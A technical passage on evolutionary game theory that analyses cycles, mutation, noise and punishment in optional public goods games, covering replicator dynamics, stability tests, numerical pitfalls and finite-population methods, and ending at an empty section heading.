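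The zero rate at the defectors' corner makes the attraction very strong. Suppose cooperators and jokers each make up 1% of a population of defectors. The jokers need about 240 units of time to reach 10%, and by the time they have taken over, the cooperators' share has dropped to roughly 10⁻⁴⁴. Cooperators then need about 250 units to replace the jokers, while the defectors' share falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁵. Defectors take another 1,000 units to recover, and by then the jokers' share is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. No real population can follow such a path, because a strategy disappears when its last user switches.

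### Adding mutation

Arenas and colleagues let each player switch at random to each of the other two strategies at rate μ. This adds μ(1 − 3x) to the rate of change of the cooperators' share x, and corresponding terms to the rates for the other two strategies. A share of zero now grows at rate μ, so the population can no longer approach the edge.

For small μ, the mixture still repels the population. The population also cannot reach the edge, so it approaches a stable limit cycle. Cooperators make up only a small part of the mixture but reach high shares in short bursts during the cycle. At very low mutation rates, the cycle stays close to the edge. It grows when jokers do more damage and shrinks as mutation becomes more frequent.

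The limit cycle disappears at a critical mutation rate, which Arenas and colleagues estimate to be roughly 0.01. For N = 5, r = 3 and d = 0.4, solving for the mixture and setting the trace of its Jacobian to zero gives 0.0095. At this rate, the mixture has 6% cooperators, 63% defectors and 31% jokers, and small oscillations around it have a period of about 37 time units. Above the critical rate, the oscillations die out and the population settles at the mixture.

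This change is a Hopf bifurcation, in which the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues changes sign and a small closed orbit appears or disappears around the equilibrium. In the joker game, the bifurcation is supercritical because a stable limit cycle surrounds an unstable mixture and shrinks to a point at the threshold. In Griffin and Wu's game, it is subcritical because an unstable limit cycle surrounds a stable mixture.

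Mutation has the same effect in pairwise rock-scissors-paper games if the mixture repels without it. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) finds a stable limit cycle below a critical mutation rate. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) gives a formula for this rate that holds whenever mutation leaves the equal mixture in place. With a win worth g and a loss costing 1, it is

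μ = (1 − g)/(3 × number of mutation paths)

If every strategy can mutate into either of the other two, there are six paths and the critical rate is (1 − g)/18, which is about 0.028 for g = 0.5. As g approaches 1, the critical rate approaches zero, so stable limit cycles exist arbitrarily close to the game with neutral cycles.

Mutation between just two strategies can be enough to produce limit cycles. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) studies players who always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move and carries an extra cost for its complexity. For some costs and mutation rates, limit cycles appear even if the only mutation is from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, or the only mutation is from defection to cooperation.

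### What mutation and other copying rules do to the loner game

In the loner game, mutation removes the cycles and leaves a stable mixture, as Arenas and colleagues point out. Mutation pulls the population towards the middle of the triangle, and the closed orbits have no outward push to balance it. In the worked example, the eigenvalues at the mixture then have a real part of about −3.4μ. At μ = 0.01, the amplitude of the oscillations halves in about 21 time units, or slightly more than one cycle. At μ = 0.001, halving takes about 205 time units, or eleven cycles, so the cycles can easily seem to persist in a short simulation.

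We can also check whether a limit cycle survives further out. The mutation terms add

μ(1 − 2f)/(1 − z) to f′

μ(1 − 3z) to z′

Dividing by the same factor as in the original proof now gives a flow that contracts area everywhere, so Dulac's criterion rules out all closed orbits.

The copying rule also affects whether the mixture is stable. Copy-if-better can stabilise or destabilise it, and best reply stabilises it. However, Hauert notes that under best reply, a population that starts with many defectors ends up all loners instead of reaching the mixture.

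In the worked example, this happens whenever fewer than a third of the participants cooperate. Cooperators do best in pairs, but even there they expect only 0.5 + 1.5f, which is less than the loner's payoff of 1 if f is below 1/3. Defectors also earn less than 1. Staying out is therefore the best reply. It draws cooperators and defectors out of the game in equal proportion, so f doesn't change. Hauert adds that if a few cooperators appear later, they can start a path from the all-loner state back to the mixture.

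Limit cycles and heteroclinic cycles are less sensitive to small changes of this kind. A modeller who finds neutral cycles should therefore add a little mutation, or change the copying rule slightly, before predicting that a real population will cycle.

### Noisy payoffs

Random changes in payoffs can also create a limit cycle. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, study pairwise games in which a random shock changes the payoffs in each generation. The shock is the same for the whole population and zero on average. Individuals reproduce, or are imitated, in proportion to e^(s × payoff), where s is the strength of selection.

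Write σ_i for the size of the fluctuations in strategy i's payoff and σ_avg for the population average of these numbers. (They are unrelated to the loner's payoff.) For small s, Wang and colleagues find that noise adds

½[(σ_i − σ_avg)² − population average of (σ_j − σ_avg)²]

to the growth rate of strategy i, before multiplication by s. Strategies benefit if their payoffs fluctuate much more or much less than the average. The effect tends to help rare strategies, because common strategies have a large influence on the average and so stay close to it.

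Wang and colleagues apply this to rock-scissors-paper, with fluctuations proportional to the payoffs. The constant of proportionality, k, is the standard deviation of a payoff relative to its mean, multiplied by √s. At the equal mixture, all three payoffs fluctuate by the same amount, so noise doesn't affect its stability. At a corner, it changes the rates to

expansion: g + k²g²/2

contraction: 1 − k²/2

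Noise thus speeds up growth and slows down shrinking. If g is slightly below 1, the mixture still repels, but enough noise makes the edge repel too, and a stable limit cycle must then lie between them. For g = 0.9, the product test shows that the edge repels only if k is above 0.33. At s = 0.1, this requires fluctuations about as large as the mean payoffs.

Too much noise gives other outcomes. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the limit cycle attracts populations from every mixed starting state, apart from the equilibrium itself, only while

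k < √2(1 + 2g)/√(1 + g + g²)

For g = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.4. Above it, stable mixtures of two strategies appear on the sides of the triangle, and the outcome depends on the starting state. Below it, stronger noise makes the limit cycle smaller.

The result depends on the copying rule. Wang and colleagues report that noise has no effect if people compare payoffs in pairs. Under proportional imitation, this is because the net flow between two strategies is linear in their payoff difference, so shocks with a mean of zero cancel out. Such noise would therefore not create a limit cycle in any game that uses the worked example's copying rule.

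### When is a cycle evolutionarily stable?

The classical definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy compares payoffs at a single population state. On a cycle the state keeps changing, so newcomers may do well at one moment and badly at another. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing average payoffs over a full period instead.

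Let p(t) be the population state on the cycle and q(t) the state on a nearby path. Let Q(t) be the average of q over the period that ends at time t, and let E(a, b) be the average payoff of a population in state a against one in state b. The cycle is an oscillatory evolutionarily stable state if, for every nearby path,

average of E(p(t), Q(t)) > average of E(q(t), Q(t))

where both averages run over one period. If the cycle shrinks to a point, the condition becomes the usual one for evolutionary stability.

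Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a cycle with this property is a stable limit cycle. If all strategies are present on the cycle, no other cycle can have the property, and the game has no evolutionarily stable state in the usual sense.

The definition's strict inequality makes sense only for paths that leave the cycle. A population that follows the same cycle slightly ahead of the residents has the same average state and earns the same average payoff, so the inequality cannot hold for it. A disturbed population can return to the cycle without returning to its original phase.

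Not every stable limit cycle meets the condition. Chakraborty and colleagues give two four-strategy games that differ only in what players earn against the third strategy. Both have a stable limit cycle, but only one of the cycles is evolutionarily stable in the new sense. To find out whether a population keeps returning to a cycle, a modeller therefore needs to test the cycle's dynamic stability directly. The new condition adds an explanation in terms of payoffs, but it has to be checked numerically because limit cycles rarely have a formula.

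The definition uses a pairwise payoff matrix without mutation, so it applies only to games with at least four strategies. To use it for the joker game, one would have to extend it to group payoffs and mutation.

### Unstable equilibria do not prove a limit cycle

When every equilibrium is unstable, a population may approach a heteroclinic cycle instead of a limit cycle. This happens in the joker game without mutation.

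*Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a correct conclusion in this way, but its main text leaves out a step. The model has cooperators, defectors and an environment that responds to cooperation. The group is more likely to play a game with diminishing returns when many people cooperate, and one with increasing returns when many defect. For some parameter values, they observe that no equilibrium is stable and that a limit cycle appears.

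The possible states in this model form a square, with the share of cooperators on one axis and the probability of diminishing returns on the other. To prove that a limit cycle exists, we must show that the population cannot approach a closed chain along the edge. With the paper's values of N = 5, r = 6 and an effect of 0.8 for each additional contributor, the side with only diminishing returns has an equilibrium at 5.6% cooperators, a saddle that attracts along the side and repels into the square. A path that follows the edge therefore leaves it at this point, which breaks the chain. Since the mixed equilibrium inside the square also repels, a limit cycle must exist.

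A modeller should generally trace the direction of movement along every side and check for equilibria there. If the sides form an unbroken cycle, the product test shows whether it attracts, provided no rate is zero. An attracting boundary cycle does not exclude a limit cycle further inside, so ruling one out requires Dulac's criterion, a conserved quantity or a similar argument.

### Numerical errors near the edge

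Simulations are least reliable near the edge, where the difference between a limit cycle and a heteroclinic cycle matters most. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. In the joker example, the jokers' share would become zero during the first round, and the simulated population would stay all defectors.

Numerical problems usually start much earlier. A program that calculates one share as 1 minus the others cannot resolve that share much below 10⁻¹⁶. Many programs also allow absolute errors of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁰ in each step. When a share is smaller than the error, it can become negative, or the error can act like a small amount of mutation and keep the strategy from getting any rarer. The output then shows regular cycles of constant size, which look like a limit cycle.

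Changing the tolerance exposes this artefact because the apparent period changes with it, whereas the period of a true limit cycle would hardly change. In rock-scissors-paper with g = 0.5, errors that keep every share above 10⁻¹⁰ would limit each stay near a corner to about 46 units of time. If they kept every share above 10⁻¹² instead, the limit would rise to about 55 units.

A better method is to simulate the logarithms of ratios of shares. Under the replicator equation without mutation, ln(x/y) changes at the rate P_C − P_D, and ln(z/y) changes at a rate equal to the third strategy's payoff minus P_D. Shares of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ then cause no difficulty, because the program stores only a number near −1,800. With mutation, shares rarely get so small, but the tolerance still has to be well below the smallest share on the cycle.

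The choice of starting state can also hide a cycle near the edge. To find where their unstable limit cycle disappears, Griffin and Wu ran time backwards, which makes the cycle attract, and started with one strategy at 99% of the population. They took the cycle to be gone once the path no longer moved inwards. Their fitted formula puts this point at w ≈ 0.649, but the product test shows that the cycle exists up to w = 0.667. The two values probably differ because the cycle expands past the starting state as w rises. The path then starts inside the cycle and moves outwards towards it, so Griffin and Wu's criterion wrongly implies that the cycle is gone.

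## Analysing games with four or more strategies

With four strategies, the population state moves inside a tetrahedron instead of a triangle, and with five it moves in a four-dimensional space. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem no longer limits the paths it can take. But each face of the tetrahedron is a three-strategy game, which the earlier methods can solve, and in many public goods games the population ends up on a face or an edge. Much of the analysis therefore consists of finding where the population goes when one strategy is missing, and whether that strategy could then invade.

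### The procedure

1. Solve every three-strategy face. Four strategies have 4 faces, five have 10 and nine have 84.
2. For each equilibrium or cycle that attracts the population on a face, compute the invasion rate of each missing strategy.
3. Look for quantities that stay constant or always move in one direction.
4. Simulate the full game from many starting states.

On a cycle, the invasion rate of a missing strategy m keeps changing, so we need its average over one period T:

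λ_m = average of (P_m − P_avg)

While m is rare, each trip around the cycle multiplies its share by e^(λ_m T). Strategies already on the cycle grow at an average rate of zero, so in the time average we can replace P_avg with the payoff of any of them. The comparison is easiest with the strategy that m most resembles. Near an attracting heteroclinic cycle, the time average never converges, so we have to examine the invasion rates of m at the corners where the population stays for long periods.

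For the third step, suppose the weights a_i add up to zero and the weighted sum of payoffs, Σ a_i P_i, is zero in every state. Then the product of the shares, each raised to the power a_i, never changes. The conserved ratio in the compulsory punishment game is such a product, with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the weighted sum is instead negative in every mixed state, the product keeps falling, which rules out equilibria and cycles with all strategies present.

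One way to spread starting states evenly is to take the negative logarithm of a uniform random number for each strategy and divide each result by their sum. With 300 starting states, there is still a 5% chance of missing an outcome that is reached from 1% of all possible starting states.

### Loners and punishers together

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Punishing and Abstaining for Public Goods*, add punishers to the loner game with N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1. A punisher contributes and then fines each defector in the group β = 1.2, at a cost of γ = 1 per fine. Punishers also fine cooperators who don't punish, at a tenth of both amounts, but only if the group contains a defector. The corner test gives:

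| Everyone is a | Everyone earns | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | – | +0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| Defector | 0 | −0.4 | – | +1 | −4.4 |
| Loner | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Punisher | 2 | 0 | −4.4 | −1 | – |

The four faces have these outcomes:

| Strategies present | Outcome | Can the missing strategy invade? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, defectors, loners | Neutral cycles | Punishers can't |
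| Cooperators, defectors, punishers | All defectors, or cooperators mixed with enough punishers | Loners can invade the defectors but not the mixture |
| Cooperators, loners, punishers | Cooperators and punishers in any proportion | Defectors can if fewer than 8.3% punish |
| Defectors, loners, punishers | All punishers or all loners | Cooperators can invade the loners and tie with the punishers |

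The first row requires the average invasion rate. Write w for the share of punishers. A punisher's payoff minus a cooperator's is

−4γy + 0.4(βw − γx)[1 − (1 − y)³]

The first term is the cost of fining defectors. The second comes from the smaller fines, and its square bracket is the probability that the group's other three members include a defector. When punishers are rare, both terms are negative whenever there are defectors, so the average rate over any cycle is negative. Near the mixed equilibrium the average rate is −1.14, which reduces the punishers' share by a factor of about a billion in one cycle of 18.4 time units. On the two larger orbits for which we found average shares, the cost of fining defectors alone gives about −0.94 and −0.44. The rate approaches zero for very large orbits because almost everyone is a loner most of the time.

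For these parameters, punishers earn less than cooperators in every state with defectors, even when punishers are common. The ratio of punishers to cooperators therefore keeps falling until either the defectors or the punishers have disappeared, so no equilibrium or cycle can contain all four strategies.

In Brandt and Sigmund's simulations, some populations end up as a mixture of cooperators and punishers, in which everyone earns 2. Others lose their punishers and cycle endlessly among cooperators, defectors and loners, with an average payoff of 1. Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006) call this bistability in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*.

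No formula is known for the boundary between the two sets of starting states. Brandt and Sigmund offer a rule of thumb that relates the sizes of the sets to the position of the unstable mixture on the edge between defectors and punishers. That mixture has 50% punishers here, so roughly half of the starting states should lead to each outcome.

As in the game without loners, drift along the line of cooperative mixtures can eventually allow defectors to invade. The option to stay out then prevents permanent defection, but it doesn't bring the punishers back in an infinite population. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues) finds that punishers usually dominate in the long run in finite populations with rare mutation.

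### Why punishers always won in an earlier model

In James Fowler's 2005 model, the same four strategies always led to a population of punishers. Brandt and Sigmund attribute the difference to two assumptions about payoffs.

Fowler's punishers fine non-punishing cooperators even when there are no defectors to punish. The invasion rate of cooperators among punishers is then negative instead of zero, so the punishers' corner is asymptotically stable and drift can't move the population away from it. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) likewise notes that fining non-punishers eliminates both defectors and cooperators.

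The other assumption is that the whole population plays in one large group. A single contributor among loners then earns r − 1 = 2 without any partners, so cooperators and punishers can invade loners at a rate of +1. There are also no small groups in which cooperators do better than defectors. The closed orbits disappear. Without punishers, the population always returns to the all-loner state after a short burst of cooperation, and punishers can then invade it easily.

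Brandt and Sigmund argue that contributing should be a risky investment whose return depends on others, so a lone contributor should not earn more than a loner. They add that early human populations numbered in the tens of thousands, but few joint projects could have involved more than a few hundred people. Both arguments support their version, although Fowler's assumption about single contributors would be reasonable for the lone farmer's flood barrier.

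### Paying for punishment in advance

Peer punishers decide whom to fine after the game, whereas pool punishers pay into a punishment fund before it. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, point out that, unlike cooperators who don't punish their peers, people who haven't paid into the fund can be identified even when there are no defectors. The fund can therefore be used to fine them too.

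Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, give the conditions under which a population of pool punishers is stable. Let each punisher pay k. Each payment costs every defector in the group qk and every cooperator who hasn't paid a fraction d of that. The population keeps out

- cooperators if dq(N − 1) > 1,
- defectors if c(1 − r/N) < k[(N − 1)q − 1],
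- loners if σ < (r − 1)c − k.

In the worked example with k = 0.2, q = 2 and d = 0.5, the invasion rates are all negative (−0.6 for cooperators, −1.0 for defectors and −0.8 for loners), so the state is asymptotically stable, unlike the mixtures of cooperators and peer punishers.

Rare pool punishers still can't invade a population that cycles among cooperators, defectors and loners, because they earn k less than cooperators whenever a game takes place. Their average invasion rate is therefore negative on every orbit, and near the mixed equilibrium it is −0.19. The population either consists of pool punishers from early on or keeps cycling without them.

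Pool punishment can also survive when nobody fines those who don't pay into the punishment fund. *Sanctions as honest signals* adds opportunists, who contribute only when they face a threat of punishment, and reports that no homogeneous state is then evolutionarily stable, but a mixture of pool punishers and opportunists is. Opportunists can invade a population of punishers because they contribute to the public good there without paying into the fund.

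### How rewards can bring in punishers

Sasaki and colleagues add a reward fund to solve the problem of getting started. Rewarders contribute to the public good and pay an amount a into this fund. An outside source multiplies the fund by r_R, a factor between 1 and N, and the fund pays out to everyone who contributed to the public good. Pool punishers get a larger share than other contributors.

A single rewarder among defectors receives the entire reward, so rewarders can invade if

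c(1 − r/N) < a(r_R − 1)

With a = 0.5 and r_R = 2, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.5. Cooperators then invade rewarders because they collect rewards without contributing to them, and defectors invade cooperators. In the compulsory game, the frequencies of these three strategies follow closed orbits like those in the loner game.

This time the missing strategy, punishment, can invade if the bonus for punishers is large enough, because their average invasion rate on the cycles is then positive. In the simulations of Sasaki and colleagues, punishers increase, cooperators decline because of the fines, and the population approaches the face with defectors, punishers and rewarders. Paths on that face move outwards to its edges and eventually reach the punishers' corner.

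Adding loners gives five strategies and one more stage. If r_R is high enough, rewarders invade the cycles of cooperators, defectors and loners, and punishers then replace the rewarders. The reward fund disappears once everyone is a punisher. Punishers could never have spread without rewards, but a modeller who studied only the final state would conclude that rewards are irrelevant.

### Incentives from an institution

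An outside authority can make the extra strategies unnecessary. Sasaki (2013) studies an institution with a budget of δ per participant in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*. The institution divides the total either among the defectors as a fine or among the cooperators as a reward. Participants pay for it through an entrance fee σ, which has the same effect on the dynamics as a loner's payoff of σ.

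In this model, each contribution is shared only among the other participants. A player who switches to defection therefore always gains c, however small the group. Without incentives, the population always returns to the all-loner state, as it does in the loner game when r is 2 or less.

With fines and compulsory participation, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's in groups of five is

−c + δ(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)

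The fine is most effective when defectors are rare. A single defector in a group of five pays 5δ, whereas each pays only δ if all five defect. For c = 1, cooperation is therefore stable if δ is above 0.2, but defection is also stable unless δ is above 1. At δ = 0.4, cooperators take over only if they start at more than 64% of the population.

Letting people stay out removes the stable state of defection. A loner among defectors avoids both the fee and the fine, so loners invade at rate σ + δ. Cooperators can invade the loners, and fines above 0.2 protect the cooperators from defectors. Sasaki concludes that cooperation always wins in the long run, so the option to abstain reduces the budget needed per participant from c to c/N.

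This conclusion holds only if newcomers occasionally appear. According to Sasaki's eigenvalues, populations in which nearly all the remaining participants defect can still end up at the all-loner state if δ is below c. The population can then reach full cooperation only after a few cooperators appear.

Rewards, by contrast, produce a stable mixture from any mixed start in the compulsory game, with 36% cooperators at δ = 0.4. Adding loners does not improve this outcome, and with r = 3 and σ = 1 they invade the mixture if δ is below 0.384. At δ = 0.3, for example, the mixture has 20% cooperators and its members earn 0.61 before the entrance fee, which is less than the fee of 1.

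### A cycle that no face contains

Solving the dynamics on the faces of the simplex is less useful when mutation keeps every strategy present. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* (Salahshour, 2021), each member of a group of ten chooses one of two public goods and whether to contribute to it, which gives four strategies. The goods have multiplication factors r₁ and r₂, and an individual's strategy and preferred good each change at random with a probability of 0.1%.

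At r₁ = 4.4 and r₂ = 2.8, all four shares rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Simulations of 10,000 individuals closely match the equation. When both factors are low, defectors dominate. As the factors rise, the outcome becomes either defection or a cycle, depending on the starting shares, then a cycle from every start, and finally a steady state with mostly cooperators. Salahshour would have missed the region with two possible outcomes if every run had started with 25% of each strategy.

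People who choose the other good leave smaller groups behind, which lets cooperators survive, as in the loner game. Defectors prefer the better good, while cooperators recover by using the worse one. Cooperation is highest when r₁ and r₂ are similar, so improving only one of the goods can reduce it. Salahshour finds the same sequence of outcomes with three goods and six strategies.

### Antisocial punishment

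All the punishment models above restrict who can punish whom. In the game with cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers, two of the four strategies contribute and only one defects, so contributors would be twice as common as defectors even if people copied each other at random.

In 2011 David Rand and Martin Nowak removed these restrictions. Players could contribute, defect or stay out as loners, and could choose separately whether to fine each of these three types. This gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, including those of antisocial punishers, who fine contributors. Cooperation collapsed, which suggested that earlier models had favored it by leaving out harmful forms of punishment.

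García and Traulsen, who first replied in 2012, show that the collapse depends on whether loners can punish or be punished. If they can do neither, nine strategies remain. Defectors can still fine cooperators, yet in simulations with strong selection cooperation is as common as with the original four strategies. These simulations use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1 in a population of 100, and each fine lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished player by 1.

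The corner test suggests why. A population of antisocial punishers, who defect and fine cooperators, has no cooperators to fine, so loners can still invade it at a rate of +1. Antisocial punishers are also worse than plain defectors at invading cooperators. A lone antisocial punisher saves 0.4 by not contributing but spends 4 on fining cooperators, so its invasion rate is −3.6.

Fining loners is far more damaging. A loner among defectors who fine loners receives 1 but pays 4 in fines, so the invasion rate falls from +1 to −3. Loners cannot invade if more than a quarter of the defectors fine them. If loners can fine contributors, the next step of the cycle, in which cooperators invade loners, fails too. Two cooperators in a group with three such loners each earn 2 but pay 3 in fines. A small share ε of cooperators then shrinks at a rate of 8ε² instead of growing at 4ε².

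Rand and Nowak's result therefore shows that conclusions can depend on which strategies a model includes, but not that antisocial punishment generally undermines cooperation. Whether a model should let loners punish and be punished depends on the situation. In García and Traulsen's example of a group hunt, people who stay away can't see who contributed, so they have no basis for punishing anyone. But in a village that fines households for missing communal work, loners would be punished.

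García and Traulsen recommend starting with all strategies of the same complexity and removing only those that the situation rules out. They describe a similar problem in models where players decide whom to help based on reputation. With one fixed rule for assigning reputations, there are four strategies and cooperation is common. If players can also choose among 16 such rules, there are 64 strategies and cooperation collapses through drift.

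The full set of 24 strategies has 2,024 three-strategy faces, too many to solve by hand. One can simulate the full set, find the strategies that become common or let others invade, and then analyse the faces that contain them.

### Abstainers who help or harm the group

The behaviour of a single strategy can matter as much as the number of strategies. We have seen that the loner game's closed orbits disappear if each loner adds a small amount, h, to what the participants share. A negative h means that loners reduce this amount instead. Khatun and colleagues vary both h and σ between −1 and 1, with N = 5 and r = 3, and find that cooperation survives in only a small part of this range.

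Their payoff formula lets us locate the limits. If σ and h are both positive, defectors and loners can coexist without cooperators, with loners making up a share σ/(σ + h) of the population. Cooperators can invade this mixture only if that share is above 46.1%, the level at which they start to earn more than defectors. Cooperation therefore survives if

h < 1.17σ

When cooperation survives, helpful loners reduce it, for the same reason that a higher r lowers the cooperators' share among participants. At σ = 0.5, raising h from 0 to 0.2 lowers the cooperators' equilibrium share from 13% to 9%.

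If loners do harm, cooperation disappears in this model. The population ends up as all loners when σ is positive, and as either all loners or all defectors when σ is negative. High mutation rates enlarge the cooperative region slightly.

The claim that any harm from loners ends cooperation depends on how the formula treats a lone participant. Khatun and colleagues state that this player gets the loner's payoff, σ, but their formula also subtracts the harm from all four loners. Participants therefore lose 4|h| when they are rare, which protects the all-loner state. If lone participants earned only σ, pairs of cooperators could still invade at σ = 1 as long as each loner did less than 0.67 of harm. The narrow range is still well supported for loners who help.

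## Checking the result in finite and structured populations

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population in which anyone can meet anyone. In a population of M people, a strategy can disappear by chance. People also often play with the same few neighbours and copy them. Chance especially affects the neutral cycles of the loner game, because a disturbed population does not tend to return to its old orbit.

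### Drawing groups without replacement

A player's N − 1 co-players come from the other M − 1 people. Suppose that m people cooperate and nobody stays out. A defector then draws co-players from a pool with m cooperators, but a cooperator draws from one with m − 1, because nobody can be their own co-player. With c = 1, the expected payoffs are

P_D = (r/N)(N − 1)m/(M − 1)

P_C = (r/N)[1 + (N − 1)(m − 1)/(M − 1)] − 1

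and the difference doesn't depend on m:

P_D − P_C = 1 − (r/N)(M − N)/(M − 1)

Defectors therefore earn more whenever

r < N(M − 1)/(M − N)

Arenas and colleagues reach the same threshold by considering a single defector among cooperators. For N = 5, the threshold is 6.33 when M = 20 and 5.21 when M = 100, compared with 5 in an infinite population. At r = 5.5, cooperators take over under the replicator equation, but in a population of 20, defectors earn 0.13 more than cooperators. If the whole population plays in one group, defectors earn more for any r.

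In the worked example without loners, defectors earn 0.424 more than cooperators when M = 100, compared with 0.4 more in an infinite population. With loners, the same kind of calculation shows that cooperators earn more than defectors when between 50 and 95 of the 100 people stay out. In an infinite population, cooperators earn more whenever loners make up more than 46.1%, with no upper limit below 100%. The finite population has an upper limit because almost all games are between pairs when only four people take part, and r = 3 does not exceed the threshold for pairs drawn from four people, which is 2 × 3/2 = 3.

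Away from the all-loner corner, this correction moves the centre of the cycles to about 49% loners but doesn't make them spiral, because the average changes in f and z still have the form used in the proof.

### How long a cycle lasts

Without mutation, chance eventually takes every population to an edge of the triangle and then to a corner, so every cycle ends in a homogeneous state. The time this takes differs between games.

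Huang and colleagues measured the time until one strategy disappears in rock-scissors-paper, where a win scores g and a loss scores −1. They averaged over 10,000 runs for each population size and value of g.

| Mixed equilibrium | Value of g | Mean extinction time |
|---|---|---|
| Attracts | Above 1 | Grows exponentially with M |
| Neutral | 1 | Proportional to M |
| Repels | Below 1 | Proportional to ln M |

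If M rises from 100 to 10,000, neutral cycles last about 100 times as long, but cycles around a repelling mixture last only about twice as long.

In the neutral case, g = 1, the product of the three shares stays constant in an infinite population. In a population of M people, each switch raises one share by 1/M and lowers another by the same amount. Under the rule of Traulsen and colleagues, in which people copy with a probability of about one half, the expected product falls by a fraction 3/M² per revision. It halves after about 23 revisions per person when M = 100 and 2,300 when M = 10,000. Averaged over all population states, the absolute fall is 1/(20M²) per revision, the figure that Traulsen and Hauert give.

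If g is slightly above 1, this outward drift competes with the inward pull of the equation. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008) calculates a critical population size above which coexistence is likely. Averaging both effects over all states, with selection at full strength, gives a critical size of about 21(g + 1)/(g − 1), which is 63 for g = 2 and 441 for g = 1.1. Huang and colleagues find no population size at which behavior changes sharply. Extinction times depend on the product M|g − 1|, and when this is small, the cycles look neutral whether g is above or below 1.

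Extinction times may not grow logarithmically for every repelling mixture. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports extinction times of order M for a model whose equation has heteroclinic cycles, which is still short compared with times that grow exponentially in M.

According to *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010), the time to extinction needs only a stable attractor where all strategies are present to grow exponentially with population size. A stable limit cycle qualifies, so in a large population it can last longer than anyone could observe. Neutral cycles last for on the order of M revisions per person, which may be long enough to matter in a large population. Heteroclinic cycles end after a few rounds unless newcomers restart them. In Topaz's simulations of the game about democratic institutions, disruptors kept returning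 only when the program reintroduced lost strategies.

A short simulation can hide these differences. In 2002, Hauert and colleagues simulated the loner game with 5,000 people who copied anyone with a higher payoff, and took the result as confirmation that the cycles are stable. The simulation ran for a million interactions, or 200 per person. If rock-scissors-paper is a guide, even neutral cycles in a population that size would take more than 1,000 revisions per person to change much.

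### The rare-mutation method

If mutation is rare enough, each new mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population then spends almost all its time in homogeneous states, and we can calculate how much time it spends in each:

1. For every pair of strategies, compute the fixation probability ρ, the chance that a single newcomer takes over.
2. Use these probabilities as the rates at which the population jumps between corners.
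3. Solve for the long-run share of time at which the jumps into each corner balance the jumps out.

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert and colleagues use a Moran process, in which the chance of being copied is proportional to 1 − s + s × payoff, where s is the strength of selection. Let q_i be the residents' value of this expression divided by the newcomers' when there are i newcomers. Then

ρ = 1/(1 + q_1 + q_1q_2 + … + q_1q_2…q_(M−1))

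If the two types always earn the same, every q_i is 1 and ρ = 1/M. For a loner among defectors in the worked example with s = 0.249, every q_i is 0.751, so ρ ≈ 0.25. The other probabilities for M = 100 are 0.08 for a defector among cooperators and 0.07 for a cooperator among loners.

When the corners form a one-way cycle, the population spends time in each in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the fixation probability of the strategy that replaces it. The rounded probabilities give 46% loners, 41% cooperators and 13% defectors, close to the published 48%, 39% and 13%. Defectors have the smallest share because loners replace them so easily.

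### Punishment in compulsory and optional games

Hauert and colleagues then added punishers who contribute and pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. The table gives the percentage of time that the population spends in each homogeneous state:

| Game | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, no punishers | 39 | 13 | 48 | – |
| Compulsory | 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| Optional | 14 | 5 | 9 | 72 |
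| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 24 | 8 | 28 | 40 |

In the compulsory game, no newcomer has a realistic chance of replacing defectors. In the optional game, loners replace defectors, and punishers can then replace loners as easily as cooperators can. Once punishers are established, only cooperators replace them, and because the two earn the same, a newcomer cooperator takes over with probability 1/M = 0.01. By the same calculation, a population of M = 1,000 consists of punishers about 93% of the time. The replicator equation gives two possible outcomes, depending on the starting state, but does not determine which is more common over a long period with mutation.

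Loners make up the population only 9% of the time, but without them cooperation disappears. Fining loners backfires because it cuts a punisher's chance of taking over a population of loners from 0.07 to 0.005. Fining cooperators who don't punish makes little difference, since punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely present together when mutation is rare.

The result for the compulsory game depends on the strength of selection. In *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), a preprint of the same work, punishers dominate the compulsory game under weak selection if

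3(N − r) < N(N − 1)(β − γ)

where β is the fine and γ its cost to the punisher. Here the left side is 6 and the right side is 14, so weak selection would favour punishers even without loners.

The method also fails in some games. If two strategies have a stable mixture, as defectors and protectors do in the quorum game, a newcomer may take a time that grows exponentially with M to either take over or die out. Proportional imitation also causes a problem in the loner game, because a lone cooperator among loners earns the same as they do, so nobody copies anybody until another mutant appears.

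### Testing the joker cycles

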